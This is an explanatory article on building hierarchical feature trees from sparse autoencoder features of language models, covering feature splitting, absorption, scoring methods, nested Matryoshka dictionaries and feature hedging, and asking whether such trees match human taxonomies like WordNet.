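# Hierarchical feature trees from sparse autoencoders, and whether they match human semantic categories

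## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what would a tree of them be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate recurring pieces called features. A good feature responds to one thing that a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A single autoencoder may yield from a few hundred to several million features, in a flat list that doesn't record when one feature is a narrower case of another.

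A feature tree places a broad feature, such as one for punctuation, above narrower ones, such as those for commas and question marks. Several groups have built such trees since 2025, and some of them present the trees as showing how language models organise concepts. Whether the trees resemble the categories people use depends first on what a feature is and what a link between two features means.

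### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the layer's activation. One can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the list has 2,304 numbers.

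Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more things than it has neurons if each thing has its own direction (a weighted pattern across many neurons) and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few directions are in use at once.

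A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two parts. The encoder holds one vector eᵢ for each feature and uses it to compute how strongly the feature fires on an activation x:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · (x − b))

Here b is a fixed offset, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero and lets none of them be negative. The decoder holds a second vector dᵢ for each feature and adds these up, each in proportion to its feature's firing, to rebuild the activation:

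x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The n features together form the dictionary, and n is usually larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

In a toy example, a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has five features with invented labels. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are the same, and b is zero. At a comma in a French sentence, the activation is x = (2.6, 1.8, 0.2). The autoencoder keeps only the two highest scores.

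| Feature | Vector | Score on x | Firing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| French text | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Legal text | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| Computer code | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.6 | 0 | none |
| Digits | (0, −1, 0) | −1.8 | 0 | none |

The two contributions add up to (2.6, 1.8, 0), which differs from the original by 0.2 on the third neuron, giving a squared error of 0.04. The error would have been 1.04 with a limit of one feature and zero with a limit of three. The first neuron's value of 2.6 combines 1.8 from punctuation and 0.8 from French, which makes that neuron hard to interpret on its own.

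Training adjusts the vectors to minimise the reconstruction loss, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over millions or billions of activations. It must also keep the number of firing features low. Early autoencoders did this by adding a penalty on the sum of all firings, λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), where a larger λ makes firing sparser but increases the error. The penalty also shrinks every firing towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the top-k rule of the toy case, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. The average number of features active on one token is the autoencoder's L0, which the researcher sets directly under the top-k rule by choosing k. The loss has changed little since. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) still gives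 the standard form as squared error plus a small auxiliary term that keeps features from going permanently silent.

This procedure does not assign meanings to features. A person, or more often another language model, labels each feature afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires, and the label fits some firings better than others. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. That share is 25% where the feature barely fires and 98% where it fires strongly. Interpreting a link between two features relies on two of these imprecise labels.

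### What happens when the dictionary grows

The case for trees began when Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same model. They looked for features that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one such feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more. They called this feature splitting, because several narrow features replace one broad feature as the dictionary grows.

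The usual textbook example, punctuation, comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). A small dictionary has a feature for punctuation marks in general, but a larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. This happens because of the sparsity limit. Suppose the activation at a comma consists of 3 units along a general punctuation direction and 1 unit along a comma direction. Two features can reconstruct it, one for each direction. A single feature whose decoder vector points along the sum of these two components reconstructs it equally well and reduces L0 from two to one. Once full stops and question marks have such features too, the general feature is no longer needed, and its direction remains only as a component of each narrow feature's decoder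 vector.

How common splitting is depends on how one counts it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) train a simple classifier for a concept on one feature, then on two, and so on, and count a split when an added feature sharply improves the classifier. In one dictionary, they found that "starts with L" had split into a lower-case feature and an upper-case feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model's personas, cites measurements of this type that average roughly 1.5 to 3 features per concept. A researcher must name the concept beforehand, so the method can miss splits that nobody thought to look for.

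Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one responds mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues attribute the split between letters and digits to tokenisation. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a digit token is a sign that the next token will not be a digit. This split helps predict text, but no person sorting kinds of data would have made it.

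### A defect or a discovery

Bussmann and colleagues treat splitting as a fault of the method. The language model may well use the general concept of punctuation, but a researcher who searches the larger dictionary for it will not find it. They also note that larger autoencoders often do worse on practical tasks, despite their lower training loss. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary that fires one feature at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure.

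Some splits look like mere fragmentation. In the clearest instance, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examined a two-valued property of simple test sentences, the order in which two names appear, and found that the autoencoders broke it into ten or more features with no discernible meaning. These features were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the split. The paper does not conclude that the autoencoder failed, because the property may not belong to the most compact description of the model's states.

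In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat the same splitting of broad features into narrower ones as direct evidence that the model's own concepts are hierarchical. They argue that an autoencoder should record this structure rather than suppress it. Bricken and colleagues had earlier proposed a milder version of this idea. They conjectured that a model has an ideal set of very fine features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. A larger dictionary would then show finer distinctions within a cluster. Their mathematics features fit this conjecture. The smallest dictionary has a few features for technical prose, while the largest has separate ones for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory.

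The two readings are more compatible than they sound, because one kind of damage that sparsity causes presupposes a hierarchy in the model. Chanin and colleagues prove that when the underlying features form a hierarchy, the pressure toward sparsity lowers the loss by keeping a broad feature inactive on cases that a narrow one covers. This is called feature absorption, and it is closely related to splitting.

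Splitting alone, though, is weak evidence for a hierarchy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small dictionary learns six features for it. A large one can learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to fire for each object instead of two. Anyone comparing the dictionaries would see broad features replaced by narrower ones, even though neither colour nor shape is above the other in the model. To tell whether a split reflects a hierarchy, one has to look at the features it produces.

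*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a rule for deciding which feature splits are worthwhile. If two properties, A and B, sometimes occur together, an autoencoder can represent them with two features, or with three mutually exclusive ones for A alone, B alone, and both. Using three always gives a lower L0, but it reduces the number of bits needed to state which features are firing only if A and B occur together often enough. Because the rule considers only description length, a split can pass it without matching any distinction that people make.

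### Trees, forests, parents and levels

A researcher builds a tree by linking pairs of features, with the broader feature as the parent and the narrower one as the child. Chanin and colleagues define this link strictly, as logical implication, so the parent must fire whenever the child does. Real links only approximate this definition, and methods differ in how closely a link must match it.

Features linked in this way form a tree if every feature has at most one parent, no chain of links loops back on itself, and all chains lead up to a single top feature, the root. A set of separate trees is a forest. Most published structures are forests, since there is no reason for features about punctuation and astronomy to share an ancestor. The distinction matters little, because adding an artificial root above the real ones turns a forest into a tree, as Cao and colleagues do. A level is a layer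 of the hierarchy that the method sets up in advance. In Luo and colleagues' method, each level is a complete dictionary, with 2,048 features at the top and 16,384 at the bottom, and a child's parent is always in the level directly above.

A tree gives each feature only one parent, so it leaves out some of the relationships between features. Bricken and colleagues saw features merge as well as split between dictionary sizes, and called the pattern "more complex than a tree". Leask and colleagues found features in large dictionaries that each resemble several features in a smaller one. They also broke down a feature for Einstein into components including scientist, Germany and famous person. A tree can put Einstein under only one of these, just as it can put the blue square under blue or square but not both.

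### What a link might stand for

Suppose a method links two features and both have sensible labels. The link could still stand for at least four different relations.

In a kind-of relation, the parent is a broader category that contains the child. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use this relation to motivate their design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, reasoning that a corgi is a dog, so an activation that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". In a part-whole relation, the child is a piece of the parent. One of Luo and colleagues' trees has a feature for daily timescales with a child for morning and afternoon, which are parts of a day rather than kinds of day. Muchane and colleagues similarly report a "Bay Area" feature with a child for Stanford.

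A shared topic is a looser link. Muchane and colleagues show a marriage feature whose children include divorce and engagement, which are related topics, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Other links rest on shared spelling, as with the upper-case and lower-case L. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) may include another example among its astronomy features. The neighbours of its feature for luminous blue variables (LBVs) in a larger dictionary include features for Lyman break galaxies (LBGs) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models (LTB). The paper finds them highly dissimilar in meaning, but their abbreviations look similar.

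One parent can have several types of children. Under "airports", Muchane and colleagues find a feature for US airports (a kind of airport), one for airport size (a topic) and one for the token "airport" itself (a spelling). Luo and colleagues have a feature for scientific disciplines that divides into one for names such as biology and physics and another for the words "science" and "scientists". Firing patterns cannot distinguish these types. Every corgi is a dog, and every word that starts with a capital L starts with an L, so both pairs satisfy the strict definition of parent and child, but only the dog pair would appear in a taxonomy.

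WordNet is one of two human-made taxonomies that serve as reference points. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began this database of English in the 1980s. It groups synonyms into sets and links each set of nouns to a broader set that it is a kind of, so corgi leads up to dog and, some steps later, to animal. It keeps part-whole links separate. Some nouns have two broader categories, so WordNet is not strictly a tree.

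ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a collection of millions of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet's nouns. Its best-known subset has 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. Each class takes its broader categories from WordNet, so a feature tree's agreement with both hierarchies counts as little more than agreement with one.

To say that a feature tree matches human categories is to make three claims, which need separate tests because each can hold where the next one fails:

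- The links are statistically real. Parent and child fire together, or have similar vectors, more than unrelated features would.
- The links are meaningful to a reader. Cao and colleagues found a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" that fires, weakly, every time a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" does. The statistics of that link are perfect, and nobody would call party names a narrower case of time.
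- The links match categories that people drew up independently. Divorce under marriage makes sense to any reader but would fail here, since the comparison is with a list of kinds that existed before anyone looked at the tree.

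## How is a tree built from features that have already been trained?

A researcher builds a post-hoc tree from features whose training is finished and took no account of links. The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect the features, from one dictionary or from several of growing size trained on the same layer.
2. Score every pair that could be a parent and a child.
3. Give each feature the candidate with the highest score as its parent.
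4. Cut the links that score below a threshold. A feature that loses its link becomes a root.

Building a tree this way needs no further training, so it works on any released dictionary, but it requires many comparisons. As a baseline for their own method, Luo and colleagues trained four independent dictionaries and inferred the links afterwards. The largest two have 8,192 and 16,384 features, which makes 134 million possible pairs between those two alone.

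When two linked features come from dictionaries of different sizes, the feature from the smaller dictionary is the parent. Within a single dictionary, the parent is usually the feature that fires more often, which is taken to be the broader one.

Using several dictionaries also gets around feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 features on a small model of children's stories and built a viewer that traces features from one size to the next. Their 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words, which fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In the 1,000-feature dictionary, a separate feature fires on "Lily", and the female-words feature no longer does. A search within the larger dictionary would therefore miss the link between the two features, but a search across dictionaries can still find it because the female-words feature in the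 300-feature dictionary fires on "Lily".

### Scores from vectors and scores from firings

The cheapest score needs only the trained weights. It is the cosine similarity of the two features' decoder vectors, d and d′:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Encoder vectors work too, and Luo and colleagues use them by default. The decoder version compares what two features add to the reconstruction, while the encoder version compares what makes them fire.

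Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two features is broader. It is also highest for two copies of the same feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* matched each feature in a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. Some pairs had almost the same vector, fired on the same inputs and had the same label, so they were the same feature appearing in both dictionaries. Other features had little in common with even their nearest neighbour, so the method needs a similarity threshold for linking features.

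The other scores count firings. In a sample of N tokens, suppose the candidate parent fires on P tokens, the child on C, and both together on B. Three scores follow:

- Co-activation rate: B / N
- Jaccard similarity: B / (P + C − B)
- Activation coverage: B / C

For a given child, N and C are fixed, so the co-activation rate and activation coverage always give the same best parent. They differ only when a threshold is applied, because a minimum co-activation rate removes rare children even if their parents cover them well.

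Jaccard similarity divides by the number of tokens on which either feature fires, so it penalizes broad parents. A parent that covers its child completely but fires a hundred times as often scores only 0.01. Coverage favors broad parents instead, since a feature that fires on every token covers every child completely. Cao and colleagues show that features roughly like this appear as false parents.

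Masked cosine similarity also uses the strength of the firings. Cao and colleagues trace it to Bricken and colleagues and Bussmann and colleagues, and describe it as the usual way to find parent-child pairs. It is the cosine similarity of two lists of firing strengths, restricted to the tokens on which one of the features fires. With the child as that feature, and p and c as the strengths of parent and child on a token, the score is

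Σ pc / (√Σp² · √Σc²)

where each sum runs over the child's tokens only. If both features always fire at a constant strength, this reduces to the square root of coverage.

The two scores can rank parents differently when a parent's strength varies across the child's tokens. If a child fires equally strongly on four tokens, a parent that fires on all four at strengths 8, 1, 1 and 1 has a coverage of 1 but a masked cosine similarity of 0.67. A parent that fires evenly on three of the four has a lower coverage, 0.75, but a higher masked cosine similarity, 0.87. Neither score depends on the overall level of the parent's firing, so a parent that fires very weakly but evenly on all four tokens gets a perfect score on both.

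### One child and three candidate parents

In this invented example, every feature fires at a constant strength. A feature for corgis fires on 10 of the 10,000 tokens in a sample, and its decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). It has three candidate parents.

| Candidate | Decoder vector | Fires on | Shared with corgi | Cosine | Jaccard | Coverage | Masked cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0, 0) | 40 | 6 | **0.80** | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
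| British royal family | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 20 | 7 | 0.36 | **0.30** | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Animals | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 400 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.02 | **0.90** | **0.95** |

Cosine similarity places the corgi feature under dogs. Jaccard similarity places it under the royal family, because much of the sample's text about corgis concerns the late Queen's pets and the royal feature is rare elsewhere. Coverage and masked cosine similarity both place it under animals.

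The dogs feature has low coverage because of absorption. The corgi vector already contains a large component in the dog direction, so the dogs feature is redundant on four of the ten tokens and does not activate. The same component also makes the cosine high.

The choice also affects the rest of the tree. If the dogs feature also has the animals feature as its parent, ranking by coverage makes corgis and dogs siblings. If the researcher sets the coverage threshold at 0.95, the corgi feature has no parent.

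Luo and colleagues report that it made little difference in their method whether they scored links by co-activation, encoder vectors or decoder vectors. That result doesn't carry over to post-hoc trees, whose features are fixed. In Luo and colleagues' method, training keeps adjusting the features to fit the links, so a poor first choice of parent can become a good one. The three scores may also have given individual features different parents, even though the average results were similar.

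*Disentangling Dense Embeddings* uses a fixed threshold, which could in principle leave a dictionary with hardly any links. Luo and colleagues instead leave the worst-scoring 20% of features without a parent, however good or bad the links are.

### Feature families

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings* also built trees within single dictionaries. Its autoencoders work on text embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. A model turns each abstract into one vector, so two features count as firing together when they fire on the same abstract, even if they respond to different sentences in it.

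The paper kept only features whose firings a language model could predict well from their labels. For each pair, it divided the number of abstracts on which both features fire by the total number on which a given one of them fires, then dropped all values below 0.1. When the divisor is the child's count, this score is activation coverage, and 0.1 is a low threshold because the strict definition of parent and child would require a score of 1.

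This low threshold leaves many links, so the paper thins them out with a maximum spanning tree. One way to build such a tree is to go through the links from strongest to weakest and keep each one unless it would close a loop. Unlike in the basic recipe, a feature can lose its best link if that link would complete a loop of stronger ones. Each surviving link points from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A feature with nothing above it, together with everything below it, forms what the paper calls a feature family.

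After finding the families, the procedure deletes the parents, rebuilds the tree from the remaining features and searches for families again, for three rounds in all. This reveals smaller families that the first tree had hidden. If two families largely overlap, the procedure keeps only one.

A typical family has five to seven features. Only 23% to 41% of features, depending on the dictionary, belong to a family that passes the paper's test of interpretability. GPT-4o also wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The median F1 score for these predictions, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. A good shared description is evidence that a family's features belong together, but a flat cluster of related topics could also have one.

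The better test of a hierarchy is whether children fire with their parent but not with each other, as separate subcategories should. In astrophysics, parent and child fired together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children of the same parent. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, and at the low end children fired with each other almost as often as with their parent. Part of the gap between the two rates comes from the method, which makes the more frequent feature the parent, and a frequent feature fires alongside any other feature more often by chance. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop abstract of the work, suggests only that feature families exist, which is appropriately cautious.

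### Hubs and spokes

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) looked for groups of features that fire on the same token, using published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity and raised the threshold for linking a pair until no connected group had more than 200 features. They therefore set the threshold to keep groups small enough for a person to inspect, not to match how strong a real link should be. For Gemma, they also had to ignore special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, because so many features fired together on them.

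Most features were not grouped with any other. To check whether the remaining groups arose by chance, the study compared how often two features fired together with the product of their separate firing rates, which is the rate expected if they were independent. Some pairs exceeded this rate, but larger dictionaries had fewer such pairs and smaller groups. This leaves fewer links for building a tree within a single large dictionary, even though large dictionaries most need organising.

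Several groups had a hub-and-spoke shape, in which one feature fires together with many others that rarely fire with each other. Luo and colleagues cite this as a hierarchy, with abstract features as hubs and specialised ones as spokes, but the published examples fit that description poorly. One group in GPT-2 Small has seven spokes, one for each day of the week. Its hub fires when the name of the day has no space in front of it, not for days of the week in general. When examined alone, the hub seems to be just another feature for Tuesday.

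In one group of features from Gemma, the spokes include features for "some of" and "all of", and the hub is a feature that Clarke and colleagues label "one of". The hub fires in every case that the group covers, so its coverage of the spokes is perfect and the recipe would make it their parent. Going by the labels, "all of" would then be a kind of "one of". The hub's label may be wrong, since a feature that fires on every such phrase might be better described as a feature for quantities in general.

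The spokes in this group also work in combination. When "some of" and "all of" fire together, the text tends to contain "most of", and as the balance between them changes, the phrase shifts gradually from "many of" to "almost all of". A tree cannot record that these meanings come from the two spokes together.

### Clusters at several scales

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped features without linking them into pairs. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and counted two features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. A window this long picks up shared topics, because the two features don't have to respond to the same word or even the same sentence.

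They then divided the dictionary into a chosen number of clusters. With two clusters, one held features for code and mathematics and the other held features for English text. With three, the English cluster split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. The method computes each division separately, so the three clusters don't have to fit inside the two, even though the result looks like the top of a tree. It also doesn't place any feature above another. The clusters are closer to types of document than to categories of things.

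The study's comparison of scores is more useful for tree-building. It tried five measures of firing together, including Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In the notation used above, with blocks in place of tokens, it is

φ = (BN − PC) / √(PC(N − P)(N − C))

The overlap coefficient, one of the five measures, divides the number of times the parent and child features fire together by the number of times the rarer of the two fires. It therefore equals activation coverage whenever the child is the rarer feature. All five measures recovered the cluster for code and mathematics, but other cluster boundaries differed between them.

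Li and colleagues also found that features that fire together have similar decoder vectors, far more than expected by chance. The match was closest for clusters based on phi. Individual pairs with a higher cosine similarity also tended to have a higher phi, though less so in the model's first layer than in the middle. Scores based on vectors and scores based on firings therefore carry some of the same information. But a match that is far from random can still be loose, so the two kinds of score can easily give a feature different parents even when they produce similar broad clusters.

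### What a single parent leaves out

In a tree, the feature for Einstein or the blue square can have only one of its broader features as a parent. The recipe chooses that parent by score alone, even when the runner-up scores nearly as high and is just as meaningful.

A toy botany example from Clarke and colleagues shows the problem, although they use it to argue that co-occurrence could reveal a model's rules of classification. Peaches and plums are fleshy fruits with a large pit, while grapes and tomatoes are fleshy fruits without one. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for each fruit and each property, and that the fleshy-fruit feature covers 95% of the peach feature's firings and the large-pit feature covers 94%. The recipe puts peach under fleshy fruit and drops its link to large pit. Peach then doesn't appear under large pit, and the tree doesn't show that the choice was close.

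If the two figures are reversed for plums, plum goes under large pit. The tree then separates plum from peach, the two most similar fruits in the example, and leaves peach beside grape and tomato. A different sample of text could reverse either placement.

One remedy is to keep every link above the threshold, which produces a network instead of a tree. The feature families partly do this. A spanning tree has no loops, but a rare feature in it can still link to two more frequent ones and sit below both, and the repeated rounds can place one feature in several families. Luo and colleagues allow neither. A network would keep peach under both of its categories, but it would also keep more false links. In the corgi example, a coverage threshold of 0.6 or just below would give the feature all three parents, including the royal family.

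## How do nested dictionaries keep broad features alongside narrow ones?

In a nested dictionary, the first few thousand features must also work as a dictionary on their own. Bussmann and colleagues developed this training method mainly to prevent feature absorption, in which a feature for dogs can fail to activate on corgis. A short calculation shows why sparsity pressure causes absorption and what nesting changes.

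### Why the broad feature goes silent

Suppose a model marks every dog with a direction u and, when the dog is a corgi, adds a second direction v at right angles to u. Both have length 1. The activation is then u for other dogs and u + v for corgis. It is never v alone, because every corgi is a dog. Chanin and colleagues analyse a pair of features for data of this kind, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

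- The dogs feature has encoder vector u − δv and decoder vector u.
- The corgi feature has encoder vector v and decoder vector v + δu.

On other dogs, the dogs feature fires at strength 1 and the corgi feature stays silent, which reconstructs u exactly. On a corgi, the dogs feature fires at (u − δv) · (u + v) = 1 − δ and the corgi feature fires at 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

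The reconstruction is exact for every value of δ. But the two firings add up to 2 − δ, so if the autoencoder is penalized for the sum of firings, its loss falls as δ increases. At δ = 1, the dogs feature does not fire on corgis, and one active feature represents what would otherwise take two.

The proof lets the corgi feature's decoder vector grow longer than 1, so the feature can fire more weakly, but the result doesn't depend on this. If the vector must keep length 1, the feature fires at √(1 + δ²), and the sum still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The top-k rule has no penalty to reduce, but full absorption frees one of the k places to represent something else in the token. Chanin and colleagues trained a variant of top-k on artificial data and found the same pattern.

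Chanin and colleagues also varied the artificial data. When all the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each of them and no absorption appeared. When the broad direction varied in strength, the broad feature usually kept firing alongside the narrow one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. It stopped firing when the broad direction was weak. They call this partial absorption. A milder form appeared when the narrow direction occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy.

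### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a word's first letter, a property that researchers can check for every word. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at the word being asked about, to test whether the activations contained information about that letter. They then looked for the features that best tracked the same letter, mainly in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models.

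One feature detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching this feature off sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature's vector, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore reaching the answer through the "short" feature.

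The absorption rate counts such cases automatically. A word counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe identifies the first letter correctly.
2. All the main features for that letter are silent.
3. One other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and its vector points at least slightly along the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, but when L0 is raised, first-letter features tend to fire on words that start with other letters. No autoencoder feature classified first letters as well as the probe did.

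The absorption rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt. A larger limitation for semantic trees is that the test covers only spelling. The proof applies to any pair in which the child implies the parent, so corgis and dogs should behave the same way, but this test doesn't measure how often they do.

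### What absorption does to a tree

Absorption lowers activation coverage and raises the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors, as in the earlier corgi example. The table gives the values for the two features above.

| Absorption δ | Dogs feature's firing on a corgi | Activation coverage | Cosine of decoder vectors | Cosine of encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
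| 0.5 (partial) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Full absorption stops the parent feature from firing on the tokens where the child fires, so a tree built from coverage misses the link between the two. Partial absorption only weakens the parent's firing, and the tree keeps the link because coverage counts weak firings the same as full ones.

In this example, the decoder vectors are at right angles without absorption, so absorption causes all of their similarity. Real models may use directions that overlap even without absorption, but a high cosine similarity between two decoder vectors is still ambiguous evidence about how the model arranges its concepts.

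Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use absorption to recover hierarchies. In the table, the two features in an absorbed pair have decoder vectors that point in similar directions and encoder vectors that point in opposing ones, so searching for this mismatch might reveal parent and child features. They leave the idea to future work and warn that the mismatch may have other causes.

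### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues call their design a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses several sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full dictionary. For each activation, the autoencoder computes all firings once, as usual, and then reconstructs the activation several times: from the first m₁ features, from the first m₂, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

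‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ features only. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

When the dogs feature is in a small inner dictionary and the corgi feature is only in the full one, the full dictionary reconstructs a corgi perfectly with or without absorption, but the inner dictionary has only the dogs feature to reconstruct it. If that feature fires at full strength, the inner reconstruction is the dog direction u and the squared error is 1. If the corgi feature has fully absorbed the dog direction, the inner reconstruction is empty and the squared error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the inner reconstruction loss, and this increase outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the sparsity penalty is heavy.

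The same loss explains why early features tend to be broad. A small dictionary reduces its error most with features that are useful on many tokens, and the first 2,048 features are used in all five reconstructions. Later features are used in fewer and can specialise in what the earlier ones fail to reconstruct. "Broad" here means useful for reconstruction, which depends on how often and how strongly a direction occurs. A concept that is narrow in meaning but common can therefore come before one that is broad in meaning but rare, so the order of the features need not match their order in a taxonomy.

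Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a known tree, in which each child direction can occur only if its parent does. They gave a standard and a nested autoencoder 20 features each, the true number. Parent features in the standard autoencoder stopped firing when their children fired, but those in the nested one kept firing, and its decoder vectors matched the true directions with only slight mixing. This test is easier than one on a real model, where nobody knows the right number of features.

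Results were similar on the small model trained on children's stories. In a nested dictionary of 25,000 features, the female-words feature still activated on "Lily", and there were also separate features for Lily and Sue.

Bussmann and colleagues mainly compared the nested autoencoder with BatchTopK, which applies the top-k limit to the average over a batch of tokens, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the first-letter absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested autoencoder and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested autoencoder needed one feature per letter on average, and BatchTopK needed three. Nesting reduced the share of variance explained from 72% to 70% and made training take about 50% longer. Some loss in reconstruction is expected because absorption uses a limited number of active features efficiently. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into the language model,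 its predictions were about as good as with the other autoencoders, at least at higher L0.

These benefits depend on the number of nested dictionaries. Using three instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but the model's predictions and the features' automated interpretability scores got clearly worse.

Nesting also showed no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which properties of the board the features should capture. At higher L0, it did slightly worse than other designs. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses up much of the available space. Still, this is one of the few comparisons on trained networks where researchers know what the features should capture, and nesting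 did not repeat its success on the artificial tree.

### What a small dictionary mixes in

Small dictionaries often fail to learn the clean broad features that the argument for nesting relies on, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few features to represent every direction, mixing correlated directions into a single feature can reduce its error. They call this feature hedging.

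In one of their examples, an autoencoder has a single feature whose encoder and decoder are the same unit vector. In the notation used above, 30% of activations are u, 10% are u + v, and the rest are zero. If the feature's vector is exactly u, it reconstructs non-corgi dogs perfectly but misses v on every corgi, so the average squared error is 0.10. A vector of roughly 0.96u + 0.29v gives the lowest possible error, about 0.07. It is slightly worse on non-corgi dogs and much better on corgis. The best single feature is therefore a dogs feature with some corgi mixed in. A sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the mixed feature fires on the same activations as the pure one would.

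Absorption comes from the pressure toward sparsity, requires something close to a hierarchy, and gets worse in larger dictionaries. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error instead. It gets worse in smaller dictionaries and requires only that two directions be correlated. If the correlation is negative, the feature for one direction includes a negative amount of the other.

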